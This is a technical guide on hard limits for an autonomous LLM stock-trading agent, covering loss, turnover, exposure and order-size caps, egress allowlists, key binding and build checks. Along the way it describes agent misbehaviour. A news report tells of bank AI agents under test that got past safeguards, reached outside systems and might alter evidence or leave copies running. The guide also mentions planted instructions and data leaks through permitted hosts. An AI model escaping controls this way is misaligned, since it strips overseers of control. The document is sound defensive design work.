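The owner can avoid assuming a normal curve by using the empirical distribution. For each recorded day, the owner finds the largest loss since the reset, then counts the days on which that loss reached each candidate limit. Sixty days of records are too few on their own. As with symbol errors, 60 days without reaching a limit can't rule out a rate of 1 day in 20, or about 13 stops a year. Supporting a claim of 0.7 stops a year would take over four years of days without a stop.

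The owner can lengthen the record with past prices by taking the positions the agent held on each day of paper trading and applying the price changes of those shares on, for example, 2,500 earlier days, including the crash of March 2020. Counting only closing losses gives too few stops, because it misses days when the loss reached the limit but shrank before the close. Valuing every share at its lowest price of the day gives too many, because the lows don't all come at the same minute. The true rate for those holdings lies between the two counts. The method can't reproduce how the agent itself would have traded on those days.

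### Choosing $2,400

Choosing a loss limit means weighing the cost of false stops against the extra loss from a real fault. Based on the fat-tailed column and the $50 cost of a needless suspension assumed earlier for symbol errors, false stops cost about $600 a year at a limit of $1,600, $170 at $2,400 and $60 at $3,200. Each $800 increase in the limit adds $800 to the loss when a real fault reaches the limit.

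On these assumptions, $2,400 is the cheapest of the three limits if such faults occur between once every two years and once every seven. For any new agent that rate is a guess, and an owner who expects more frequent faults has good reason to start at $1,600 and accept a suspension a month. The example account uses $2,400 because its other limits should stop many faults before the loss reaches that amount.

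The daily loss limit stays fixed in dollars. Tying it to recent volatility would keep the rate of false stops steady, but it would let the agent lose the most in the worst markets. In Kaminski and Lo's turbulent state, a limit of three standard deviations would be more than $6,000.

### Turnover and the rate of orders

Suppose a fault erases the agent's record of its purchases. It buys $2,000 of a share, sells the position because it has no record of buying it, and starts again. If each trade costs 10 basis points (0.1%), each round trip loses $4. A loss limit of $2,400 would not stop the agent until it had made 600 round trips.

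A turnover cap stops this much sooner. The example agent plans to trade $40,000 a day, and a cap of $100,000 leaves room for a busy day. At 10 basis points, that limits trading costs to $100 a day, and the faulty agent reaches the cap after 25 round trips. The cap is also just enough to sell the whole account once or replace half of it with other shares. An agent that tries to trade more than that in a day should probably wait for a person.

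Under this plan, trading $40,000 a day at 10 basis points costs about $10,000 a year, a tenth of the account. Large US shares may well cost less to trade. Feng and colleagues assume 5 basis points on each purchase or sale in their historical tests, which would halve that cost. Published results are little help in judging whether an agent's returns would cover its trading costs. Xia and colleagues found that only 47 of 80 tested trading systems reported explicit transaction costs.

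An order that would take turnover past $100,000 should be refused, and the attempt should also suspend the agent. The cap blocks further orders for the rest of the day either way, but without a suspension the agent could start on a fresh $100,000 after each reset and waste another $100 every day. Turnover includes sales that close a position, and it has to include working orders at their full value until they fill or the agent cancels them. For a market that never closes, a rolling 24-hour total is safer than a daily one, because a daily total would allow $100,000 just before the reset and another $100,000 just after it.

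The agent also needs a limit on how fast it can submit orders. Fifty orders of $2,000 use up the turnover cap, and at ten orders a second that takes 5 seconds. No person can step in that quickly, and the broker's reports may arrive too late to keep the running totals correct. A rate cap of one order every ten seconds stretches the same fifty orders to about 8 minutes. It would hardly restrict an agent that is working properly, which could still send its 20 orders for the day in a little over three minutes. The rate cap should count every order submitted, including those later cancelled, because an agent that places and cancels orders all day has no turnover but can still flood the broker with messages.

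The time between valuations matters for the same reason. Steward checks its daily loss every 30 minutes. The example account normally moves by about $220 in that time, so the check would usually detect a breach after the loss had passed the limit by a couple of hundred dollars. But an agent sending ten orders a second could place 18,000 orders between checks. If the market filled them all at $2,000 each, the trading costs alone would be $36,000. A slow loss check is therefore acceptable only if the agent also has a rate cap and a turnover cap.

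An agent can trade too much and keep reversing its decisions without reaching either cap. Feng and colleagues replayed 20 mornings of recorded data, comparing Steward's team of agents with a single model that read the same raw information and decided alone. The single model put 41% of the account into new positions each morning, against 19% for the team, and reversed its recent decisions two and a half times as often. Over the next five days, its choices trailed the S&P 500 by 1.35 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.44, while the team's returns were indistinguishable from the index's. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that 20 mornings are too few to rank the designs by return. At the single model's rate, an agent with a $100,000 account would buy $41,000 of shares a day. If it sold as much to pay for them, it would trade $82,000 and stay under the example's turnover cap.

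### Limits that others have published

Topstep Brokerage's *The value of setting a daily loss limit* calls a 1% limit, or $1,000, common for a trader with $100,000. On the example account, that limit would cause a false stop about once a week. But the advice is for people, and is partly meant to make a losing trader stop and think. A pause does a human day trader little harm and may prevent an angry attempt to win the money back, whereas a suspended agent stays off until somebody investigates.

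FTMO's daily limit of 3% of the initial capital, or $3,000 on this account, is looser than the $2,400 adopted here. FTMO also limits slower losses by setting a floor at the highest balance at the end of any earlier day, minus 10% of the initial capital. On a $100,000 account, the floor starts at $90,000, rises to $94,000 if the account closes a day at $104,000, and never falls. An agent that lost $2,000 a day for five days would be down $10,000 without reaching the $2,400 daily limit, so an owner may want a cumulative limit as well.

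CrossTrade also lists a limit on consecutive losing trades, which is easy to set too low. If the example agent completes ten trades a day and each is as likely to lose as to win, it will have five losses in a row on about one day in nine.

Steward has the most complete published rule set of these, and ordinary code enforces it before any order reaches the broker. The code refuses every purchase after a 3% daily loss. It also refuses a purchase that would

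- take cash below zero,
- put more than 20% of the account in one position or 40% in one sector,
- raise net exposure above 90%, or
- open a position without a stop order, a standing instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level.

Steward's circuit breaker, a separate program, measures the daily loss every half hour and at each stage of the morning session. If the loss reaches 3%, it cancels the orders waiting to open positions and sells everything. Steward's blocking rules don't include a turnover cap, but allowing only the morning session to buy limits turnover. A language model reviews the plans that pass the blocking rules and can reject or shrink them, but it cannot approve anything the code has blocked.

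The breaker never had to sell in 102 trading days. This is little evidence of whether it works, because the account's volatility was only 9% a year, so a loss at the 3% daily limit would have been a move of more than five standard deviations. Over the same months, the account's largest fall from a peak was 6%, twice the daily limit, but no single day's loss tripped the breaker.

Enforced limits like these are rare in academic designs. Of the published trading-agent schemes that Wang and Saxena (2026) sampled in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, seven had released code, and none of the seven enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model. In their simulated market, hundreds of similar agents caused crashes, and adding automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model prevented them.

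### Whether loss limits help or harm returns

Nearly all the research on this question concerns rules that sell after a loss and buy back later. Suspending trading leaves existing positions open, so it avoids the main costs found in these studies but also gives up much of the protection that selling provides.

Kaminski and Lo give the basic argument against selling after a loss. If returns follow a random walk, a past loss doesn't help predict tomorrow's return, so a rule that sells after a loss only moves the money into cash for part of the time. The rule's cost is the share of time spent in cash multiplied by the extra return that shares earn over cash. If that extra return is 6% a year and the money is in cash 5% of the time, a $100,000 account gives up $300 a year.

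The result changes if losses tend to continue. In Kaminski and Lo's model of momentum, selling raises the average return when the correlation between one period's return and the next is at least as large as the strategy's Sharpe ratio (its return above cash divided by its volatility) over the same period length. Jeon and Masturzo (2025), in *Stop the Losses!*, note that a good annual Sharpe ratio of 1.0 is only 0.063 when measured daily, so the condition is easier to meet than it sounds. But Kaminski and Lo's table gives the daily correlation for S&P 500 futures as −0.06, although they describe it as positive in the text. Their tests fit the negative figure better, since rules working over a few days mostly reduced returns, while some working over months improved them. One monthly version added 1.5% to the return and reduced volatility by 5%, but it moved the money into Treasury bond futures,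 so part of the gain may have come from the bonds.

Trading costs make tight limits worse. Lo and Remorov (2017), in *Stop-loss strategies with serial correlation, regime switching, and transaction costs*, found that tight stops on individual US shares tended to do worse than holding the shares, mainly because of these costs. *Using Trailing Stop-Loss Rules to Reduce Risk* found that costs eliminated even the advantage in downside risk for stops tighter than 10%. In a simulation by CFA Institute (2026), results fell steeply when stops were too tight but only gradually when they were too wide. An owner unsure between two limits therefore has some reason to prefer the wider one, at least where reaching the limit triggers a sale.

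The argument for loss limits is that they reduce risk. Dai (2021) found that stop-loss rules lowered average returns against an optimised benchmark but reduced overall and downside risk, especially in falling markets. Jeon and Masturzo tested a range of stop-loss settings on 25 years of data for a strategy spread across shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. No setting improved the strategy's return or Sharpe ratio after costs, and the tightest stop, combined with selling the whole position, made the Sharpe ratio negative. Wider stops reduced performance only slightly and made the worst fall smaller. They would have helped in the crash of March 2020. In April 2025 they would have made no net difference to a second, trend-following strategy, which would have sold before prices rebounded.

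Results for individual shares vary even more. With one method in *Determining Optimal Stop-Loss Thresholds via Bayesian Analysis of Drawdown Distributions* (2016), a trading strategy ended with 16% less money on Autodesk and 11% more on American Tower than the same strategy without stops.

Historical averages can't settle whether a loss limit is needed, because they assume that the strategy will keep behaving as it did. *WARNING* defends stop-loss policies because a model may leave out some part of reality that causes large losses. This argument is stronger for a language model that may be acting on a planted instruction or a broken data feed. The limit is meant for days when the agent isn't working properly, which Kaminski and Lo's random walk doesn't describe.

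In the most relevant test of a daily limit, Feng and colleagues ran Steward's fixed rules on prices from 2015 to 2026, replacing the language models with a simple program that bought recent winners. Adding the 3% breaker to the other rules cut the annual return from 50% to 41%, but raised the Sharpe ratio from 1.09 to 1.30 and reduced the largest fall from 60% to 33%.

Those returns are inflated because the test used a list of shares drawn up in 2026, and the paper treats only the differences between versions as meaningful. After a day's loss of 3% or more, the breaker in the test sold everything at the close and bought it back at the next morning's open, so its entire benefit came from being out of the market overnight. Suspending an agent with its shares still in the account would not have had this benefit, because the agent would have held them through those nights.

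## Limits on order size and on exposure to one symbol

A daily loss limit can't act while the market is closed. If a share closes at $200 and opens at $160, the loss depends only on how much of it the account held overnight. The owner therefore has to cap each holding in advance, and the cap follows from the loss limit:

exposure cap = L / g

The cap on exposure to one symbol is L/g, where L is the daily loss limit and g is the largest overnight fall in the share price that the account should withstand without losing more than L. In the example account, L is $2,400, so if g is 20%, the cap is $12,000, or 12% of the account.

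The 20% gap is a judgement, and the cap depends heavily on it. A gap of 10% would allow $24,000 in one share, while a gap of 50% would allow only $4,800, little more than two ordinary orders. A tighter cap also forces the agent to spread its money more widely, since a fully invested account needs at least 9 different shares under a $12,000 cap and at least 21 under a $4,800 cap. Steward, the paper-trading system with the 3% loss limit, allowed 20% of the account in one position, so a 15% gap in that position could have used up its daily limit.

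The loss can still exceed $2,400 under this cap. A 40% fall in a full position loses $4,800, and the formula leaves out that day's gains and losses on other positions. To leave room for an ordinary bad day, an owner can first subtract one standard deviation of daily profit and loss, which gives a cap of ($2,400 − $800) / 0.20 = $8,000. The example uses the $12,000 cap, even though a 20% gap on a bad day will take the loss past the limit.

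### What counts towards the exposure cap

Exposure includes open buy orders as well as the position itself. The FIA guide advises counting these orders even when they can't fill immediately, so that the limit still holds if they all fill later. This is more important because a buy order waiting at $190 fills only if the share price drops to $190, so the holding grows while the price is falling.

Unfilled sell orders shouldn't offset purchases when exposure is calculated. If the account holds $10,000 of a share and has a $4,000 sell order waiting, a new $4,000 purchase could fill first and raise the holding to $14,000, even though the two orders would cancel out if both filled.

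Changes to existing orders need the same checks as new ones, as the FIA advises. Otherwise an agent could place an order for 10 shares and then change it to 1,000. When the policy service checks a change, it should replace the old order with the new one in the total, or it will count the same purchase twice.

A position can also exceed the cap without a new order. For example, a holding of $11,500 passes $12,000 if the share price rises by 5%. The agent has not malfunctioned in this case, so the policy service should refuse further purchases of the share but leave the agent running. A falling price makes room for more purchases under the cap. If a full position loses 10%, the agent can buy another $1,200 of the share, and if it keeps buying as the price falls, it can spend far more than $12,000 over several weeks. A second cap of $12,000 on the total cost of the position prevents this.

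The cap on exposure to one symbol has to apply to the whole account. If two agents trade in the same account and each has its own $12,000 cap, they can hold $24,000 of one stock between them. Professional firms face the same problem on a larger scale, and the FIA describes position limits for single instruments, individual traders, groups of traders and whole firms.

### When several shares fall together

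Separate caps on each symbol may not keep losses within the daily limit when several shares fall together. Suppose the agent holds $12,000 in each of eight chip makers, $96,000 in all. Every position is within its cap, but a 5% fall across the industry costs $4,800, twice the daily loss limit.

If each share has a daily standard deviation of 2%, or $240 per position, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the eight together is

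$240 × √(8 × (1 + 7ρ))

The table shows how often such a portfolio would reach the $2,400 loss limit under the random-walk model used for the false stops. The figures are illustrative.

| Correlation between the shares | Daily standard deviation | Reaches the $2,400 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $680 | once in about 10 years |
| 0.3 | $1,195 | 11 times a year |
| 0.8 | $1,744 | 43 times a year |

The owner can fix this by capping each group of related shares, using the same formula. To limit the loss from an 8% overnight fall in one industry to $2,400, the owner would set the group cap at $2,400 / 0.08 = $30,000, enough for two and a half full positions. The policy service then checks each purchase against both caps.

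Some instruments are so closely related that they should share a single $12,000 cap, such as two classes of shares in the same company, or a share and a fund that doubles that share's daily return. The fund should count at twice its value.

Applied to the whole market, the formula allows the account to hold no more than $48,000 in shares, with the rest in cash, if a 5% overnight fall in all shares is to stay within the $2,400 loss limit. A fully invested account would exceed that limit whatever the caps on single shares. The owner has to hold more cash, raise the limit, or accept that losses from a market-wide fall can exceed it.

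### The largest single order

The exposure cap would let the agent spend $12,000 in one order, six times its usual size. A separate cap on order size catches mistakes earlier. It should be the smallest of these numbers:

- a margin above the largest normal orders in the paper-trading record,
- a small share of the stock's average daily volume, and
- a third of the exposure cap.

In 60 days of paper trading, the example agent would place about 1,200 orders. If the 99th percentile of order size is $3,000, about 12 orders would be larger than that. Setting the cap a third above the percentile gives $4,000. The single largest order is a poor basis for the cap because it may have been an error. The owner should read each of the 12 largest orders before going live.

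The volume limit protects against orders large enough to move the price. At 0.1% of daily volume, it allows an order of $500,000 in a stock that trades $500 million a day, so it never restricts orders for the large companies in the example. For a small company whose stock trades $2 million a day, it allows only $2,000.

A third of the exposure cap is also $4,000. At that size, a single mistaken purchase can use no more than a third of the exposure allowed in one symbol, and if the price then gaps down 20%, the account loses $800, which is one standard deviation of its daily profit and loss. The order-size cap for the example account is therefore $4,000, the smallest of the three numbers.

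If the cap applied to sales, the agent would have to split the sale of a full position into three orders. For this account, it is simpler to exempt sales up to the number of shares held, minus any already in open sell orders. This is safe because the account can't sell short and its holdings are small. A firm that can sell short needs size caps on its sales too.

### Caps in shares as well as dollars

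A dollar cap relies on a price, which may be wrong or missing. If the price feed shows $2 for a $200 share, an order for 500 shares appears to cost $1,000 and is allowed under the $4,000 cap. It really costs $100,000, the whole account. A second cap of 25 shares would reject the order whatever price the feed shows. At $200, the dollar cap allows only 20 shares, so it is normally the tighter limit. The share cap becomes tighter only if the price falls below $160.

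A cap in shares alone isn't enough either. In a one-for-ten reverse split, a company replaces every ten shares with one, so a $200 share price rises to $2,000. The 25-share cap would then permit a $50,000 order, which the dollar cap would reject.

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built a crypto trading bot called Lobstar Wilde with $50,000 in funds. Finder, a consumer finance site, reports that on 22 February 2026, days after it was built, the bot mistakenly sent its entire holdings to a stranger on X instead of a small tip. The stranger had asked for 4 SOL, an amount of cryptocurrency then worth a few hundred dollars. The bot sent about 52.4 million units of a token called LOBSTAR.

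Accounts of the cause differ. An observer quoted by HODL FM, a crypto news site, suggested that the intended transfer was 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and that the bot got the quantity wrong by a factor of a thousand. According to DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*, the developer said that a session reset erased the bot's record of its balance, so it treated its whole stock of tokens as a new purchase. A cap of 100,000 tokens per transfer, enforced outside the model, would have blocked the payment in either case.

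The tokens' value was much harder to establish. The bot put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) gives a value of about $442,000 at market prices and reports that the recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000. Any sensible dollar cap would have caught an error this large, but the number of units is a more reliable measure for a thinly traded token.

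The payment was also a transfer, so a check that covers only trades would have missed it. The example agent has no permission to move money or shares out of the account.

### Hard blocks and warnings at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The order was therefore for 58 million units of an index priced at about $7,684 each, and the order system created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

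The trader checked one field that should have shown the basket's value. That field's price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value, but the trader didn't look at them.

Citigroup's system had two kinds of limit. A hard block stops an order, and the trader can't override it. A soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss. The basket produced 711 messages, 65 of them hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority. The messages appeared in one pop-up box that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader dismissed all the soft blocks without scrolling through the list.

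| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | none | $444bn |
| Hard blocks in the order system | $248bn | $196bn |
| Missing data and closed markets | $7bn | $189bn |
| Suspensions during execution | $163bn | about $25bn |

The execution algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, which limited the damage. By the time the trader cancelled the basket about 14 minutes later, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, each after a 30% discount for settling.

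The hard blocks applied only to orders for individual stocks, with limits of $2 billion or 200 million shares each. They stopped 58 orders, and the other 291 went ahead. No hard block covered the basket's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the whole basket. A $100 million soft block on the total did trigger, but it displayed only a message that the system couldn't calculate the value because it had no market data.

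A soft block does little to control an unattended agent, because the agent itself decides whether to dismiss it. Every limit that matters therefore has to be a hard block, though warnings can still go to the owner's log. If the policy service can't calculate an order's value, it should refuse the order.

Citigroup's 58 blocked orders came from the same mistake as the 291 that got through. An agent may likewise send several orders from one decision. If the policy service rejects one of them for being far too large, it should also hold the others by suspending the agent.

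The trader eventually found the mistake by looking at exposure. A risk screen showed a fast-growing short position of $800 million when it should have shown a net long position of $1.075 billion. The staff covering real-time monitoring that morning had received 284 alerts about large orders and hadn't acted on them.

After the incident, Citigroup cut the hard block on a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million and added one of $4 billion on the whole basket. An order ten times too large would probably still have passed both limits, because the intended basket averaged about $166,000 per stock. A bank's desk needs limits high enough for its largest clients' orders, but the owner of a small account with regular orders can set the cap at twice the usual order.

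### Limits too high to work

Merrill Lynch had hard blocks, but set many of them so high that they rarely stopped anything. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) announced a $12.5 million penalty for controls that failed to stop erroneous orders. The agency found that the firm had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill limited a single order to 5 million shares, about 63 times the daily volume. Limits for some other strategies were as high as 25 million shares, and Merrill cut these to 50,000 after the investigation began. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

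The erroneous orders were small compared with those limits. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a lawyer's summary of the SEC's order, describes a sale of 381,020 shares in Qualys that used the wrong algorithm and drove the price down by more than 99% in under two seconds. Another trade, for 200,000 shares in Tyco, went to the market all at once instead of over a day and raised the price by 4%. A limit of 50,000 shares per order would have rejected both.

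Merrill reviewed its controls and confirmed that they were in place and working as designed, but it didn't check whether the thresholds were low enough to stop a mistake. The exchanges had evidence that the thresholds were too high. ICE's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016), which announced a separate fine, says that the firm had filed more than 200 requests to cancel clearly erroneous trades.

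An owner can test a cap on order size by running plausible mistakes through it. If the example agent adds a zero to a $2,000 order, the cap rejects the resulting $20,000 order. If the agent repeats the Citigroup error and enters 2,000 as a number of shares instead of dollars, a $20 share price produces a $40,000 order. The broker would probably accept that order if the account had the cash, so the owner's cap may be the only control that stops it. A doubled order of $4,000 would pass, but the account could absorb the mistake.

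One of Merrill's errors also shows why a price should be checked before anyone acts on it. On 17 May 2013, two sell orders in the last minute of trading drove Anadarko Petroleum's share price from $90.24 to $0.01. The exchanges later cancelled every trade at or below $87.56. An account with $12,000 of Anadarko would have appeared to lose almost all of it, far more than a $2,400 daily loss limit. If that false loss had triggered an automatic sale, the owner would have had to rely on the exchanges to cancel it.

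### Why checking each order separately is not enough

A check that looks at one order at a time can refuse a trade and then accept the same trade in pieces. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that rejects an order for 60 lots (a lot is a fixed trading unit) but accepts six orders for 10 lots at the same price. In the example account, an agent whose $20,000 purchase has been refused could send five purchases of $4,000, each within the order-size cap. The exposure cap accepts three and refuses the fourth, if it counts working orders and the pre-trade check uses it. In 2012, the US broker Knight Capital had a position limit that wasn't connected to its order system.

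Extra checks can also block useful trades, and the TradeGauntlet simulator was built to measure this effect. Nandi and colleagues ran 1,680 simulated sessions of 12 minutes each, 1,440 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with its Claude Sonnet 5.5. Every minute, the model received the current prices, its own working orders and fills, and the reason for any rejection, and replied with new orders. The model had to buy 40 lots cheaply in half the sessions, and in the rest it had to make a market, which means offering to buy and sell at the same time and earning the difference between the two prices.

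Some sessions had no checks. In others, a per-order check rejected any limit order (one with a fixed worst price) larger than twice the quantity usually available at the best price. It also stopped the agent from trading with itself and from having orders at more than two prices on one side of the market. A third group of sessions added an aggregate cap, which applied the same size limit to the combined total of the agent's waiting orders on one side.

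Surveillance rules then flagged suspicious patterns in the record. Every alert was for a self-match, a trade in which the agent was both buyer and seller. Without checks, and with no reminder about conduct in its prompt, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. Haiku did it in 3 of 240, counting sessions with and without the reminder. Both versions of the check reduced the number to zero by rejecting any order that would match the agent's own, so the result doesn't show that the models had stopped making the mistake.

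The version with the aggregate cap reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills (the smaller of the quantities it bought and sold) by about 15%. The other restrictions seem to have caused most of this drop. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the rule on the number of prices, 16 would have caused self-matches, and 9 exceeded the aggregate cap.

A rejected order doesn't always mean a lost trade, so these counts are only indirect evidence. In tests with simple scripted traders, the cap's effect varied. One large market maker lost no volume to the cap alone, but lost 9% when a limit on frequent cancellations was added. A more patient one lost 31% of its volume to the cap, though its profit didn't change detectably. Halving the cap almost completely stopped the large market maker from trading.

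In the buying task, which is closer to what the example agent does, neither model triggered an alert. The aggregate cap reduced the share of the order that Haiku completed by about 5 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 10. The simulated market has one instrument, and both models come from one company, so these percentages can't be used to predict how a $12,000 cap would affect trades in real shares. An owner can measure that effect in paper trading by recording which rule rejected each order and whether the agent completed the trade later.

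### When an oversized order should suspend the agent

The size of the excess matters, and a single attempt to buy more than $12,000 of one share should suspend the agent. Such an order would not be allowed even if the account held none of the share, and it is at least six times the agent's usual order. The likely causes are a wrong unit, an extra digit or a planted instruction. If a healthy agent does this on 1 day in 1,000, the chance of a fault is about 50% under the assumptions used for forbidden symbols.

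An order of $4,500 is much weaker evidence of a fault. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a healthy agent's orders is somewhat above $4,000. At 20 orders a day, the agent attempts one on about 1 day in 50. The chance of a fault is just under 5% after one attempt, roughly the point at which suspension is worth its cost, and about 56% after attempts on two consecutive days. A healthy agent whose mistakes were unrelated would have two such days in a row about once in ten years.

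Attempts to exceed the exposure cap are probably more common than attempts to exceed the order size limit, because an agent can easily overlook its own working orders. The policy service should reject any purchase that would exceed the cap and tell the agent how much room is left, so repeated attempts after that mean the agent is ignoring the response.

| Event | Response in the example account |
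|---|---|
| Purchase above $12,000 | Reject it and suspend at once |
| Purchase above $4,000 and up to $12,000 | Reject it; suspend on the third in one day, or if another follows on the next trading day |
| Purchase that would take exposure above $12,000 | Reject it; suspend on the fifth in one symbol in a day |
| The same, after an oversized order in that symbol was rejected earlier in the day | Reject it and suspend at once |
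| Order that would trade against the agent's own | Reject and count it |
| Purchase above $4,000 that reaches the market | Suspend at once, because the check has failed |

The counts of three and five are starting values. If a healthy agent often reaches them in paper trading, the owner should first make sure the agent can see its working orders and remaining room, and raise the counts only if that doesn't help.

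## Connections involving a new host

Someone with the account's key can send an oversized purchase straight to the broker, bypassing the pre-trade check. The $4,000 order cap and the $12,000 exposure cap do not limit such an order. An unfamiliar machine in a log may be the only early sign that orders can bypass the check.

"Contact with an unknown host" can refer to three different events, and each appears first in a different log.

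| Event | What it may mean | Where it appears first | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent contacts an unlisted destination | A planted instruction, a leak of data or keys, a software update, a supplier's new server | The log of the proxy that carries the agent's outgoing traffic | The owner, at the proxy |
| Someone uses the trading key from an unregistered machine | A stolen key, or the owner working on a new laptop | The broker's access log | The broker |
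| A copy of the agent runs on an unapproved machine or from an unapproved build (version of the software) | A forgotten test, an automatic restart, an old version, an intruder | The policy service's log, or the cloud provider's record of new machines | The policy service, or the owner through the cloud account |

The controls below assume that the agent runs on a machine its owner controls. If it runs on an AI company's servers, that company chooses the destinations, machines and software versions, and the owner can only restrict what the connection to the broker allows.

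### A list of permitted destinations

The example agent needs to reach very few hosts: the pre-trade check, a supplier of market data, a supplier of news, and the company that runs its language model. The owner sends all the agent's outgoing traffic through a proxy, a program that opens connections on behalf of other programs. The agent requests a host by name, and the proxy opens the connection if that name is on an allowlist. Otherwise, it refuses the connection and logs the refusal. A firewall also has to block all traffic that doesn't go through the proxy, because otherwise any program on the machine could bypass the proxy.

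The broker should not be on the agent's list of allowed hosts. The program that runs the pre-trade check can hold the broker key and be the only program able to reach the broker. The agent can then propose orders but can't send them.

An agent can still leak data through a permitted host. When traffic is encrypted, the proxy normally sees the host's name but not the content, so the agent could send anything it can read to a file-sharing site on the list. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, suggests inspecting agents' calls at the proxy for sudden jumps in their rate, unusually large transfers and repeated refusals.

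Open web research doesn't fit a short list of allowed hosts. An owner who wants it can give the job to a separate program that holds no keys and returns only text. That text could still carry a planted instruction to the agent, and the agent could still reveal information through the searches it requests. This arrangement therefore works only if the agent can't access the broker key.

### Keys that work only from registered addresses

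A broker can tie a trading key to a registered, fixed network address and reject orders sent from any other address. A thief who copies the key can't trade with it unless he also gains access to the registered machine or its network.

In India, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the securities regulator SEBI, requires brokers to allow automated access only through a client-specific key and a static IP address (one that doesn't change) that the broker has approved. The stated purpose is to make the software provider and the investor traceable. After two extensions, the framework has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026 (SEBI, 2025).

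According to the National Stock Exchange of India's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), only "tech-savvy" investors who run their own algorithms need to have their own address registered with the broker. A vendor's algorithm has to run on the broker's servers, and its orders come from the broker's address.

Some brokers and vendors seem to have applied the tech-savvy category too broadly. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported in November that the exchange had warned them against using it for ordinary investors. Brokers must get each client in the category to confirm that they qualify and to give up the exchange's complaints procedure for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. A broker that doesn't may have to pay ₹5,000 per client, up to ₹100,000.

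The exchange's standards also require brokers to log out every automated session daily, according to Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*. The broker FYERS requires a new two-factor login each trading day, so a stolen session soon expires, and an agent can't trade unless its owner logs in. An owner who gives the agent the means to log in by itself loses this daily check.

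Address checks don't stop every intruder. FYERS's *What are the new SEBI rules for retail algo trading* (2026) says the check applies to order requests, so someone with a stolen session might still be able to read the account's positions from another address. An address also identifies a network connection, which many machines and programs can share. If an intruder takes over the registered machine, their orders come from the registered address and pass the check.

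Outside India, the available restrictions depend on the broker. Interactive Brokers' *How We Protect Your Account* describes a setting that restricts logins to listed IP addresses, with a separate list for each trader if needed. Trading Technologies, which makes software for professional traders, lets a firm restrict all its users to certain addresses and exempt individual users, but exempting the agent's login would remove this protection. On the forum of Alpaca, a US broker, a customer complains in *[Feature Request] API Key IP Allowlisting* that a leaked key would work from anywhere, and says the dashboard's field for permitted addresses is disabled. This is one customer's account, and Alpaca may have changed the setting since.

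An owner can test the restriction by using an unregistered machine to place an order for one share at a price far below the market. The broker should reject the order. If the broker accepts it, the key isn't protected, and the owner can cancel the order.

### Identifying the machine and the build

The owner can distinguish machines that share an address by giving each approved machine its own certificate, a signed file paired with a secret key that stays on that machine. Each machine proves it has its secret key whenever it connects, and the pre-trade check rejects orders from any machine that can't.

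To identify the build, the program that installs the agent computes a hash of the agent's code, prompts, tool list and settings. A hash is a short code that changes if any of these change. The program issues a certificate only if the hash matches one that a person has approved. The agent shouldn't report its own hash, because an altered copy could report the old one. The hash also can't cover a language model on another company's servers, so the owner should request a fixed model version where the company offers one, and log the version named in each reply.

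Under Indian rules, the exchange does a similar check, since brokers need its approval for any change to a registered algorithm. Investors who write their own algorithms have to register them only if the algorithms send more than 10 orders a second. The example agent sends 20 orders a day, so it would be exempt and its owner would have to do the check.

The policy service should accept orders from only one copy of the agent at a time, even if every copy runs an approved build on an approved machine. Suppose the cloud service starts a second copy because the first was slow to respond. Together they place 40 orders a day worth $80,000, which is under the $100,000 turnover cap, so the cap doesn't stop them. The policy service can prevent this by giving the running copy a permission that expires after a minute unless the copy renews it, and refusing every other copy in the meantime. The build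 check would catch an old version left on one server, as happened at Knight Capital in 2012.

According to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), several large and mid-sized US banks tightened similar controls in 2026 after AI agents under test reached the systems of outside organisations. The banks gave their internal agents fewer credentials, restricted what the agents could do and which systems they could use, and separated them more firmly from other technology. They also kept test environments apart from the systems that run daily business, and made passwords, activity records and security controls harder for agents to reach, partly so that an agent couldn't alter the evidence of what it had done.

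The banks were still studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's login. They were also reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent and identify any processes it had created, which matters because a copy could keep running after the original stops. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and some details came from only one of them. Reuters gave no measure of how well the restrictions work and reported that no bank had suffered such an incident.

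A private owner can copy the simplest of these measures by giving the agent its own login. If the agent uses the owner's password, the broker's log can't show which of them acted, and the broker may lock the agent out. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that in October 2026, banks including Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase were blocking outside agents, some of which had logged in with passwords customers had given them. According to Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*, the chief executive of Charles Schwab, a large US broker, said he received a daily count of blocked agents and that there weren't many.

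### Suspending before any order looks wrong

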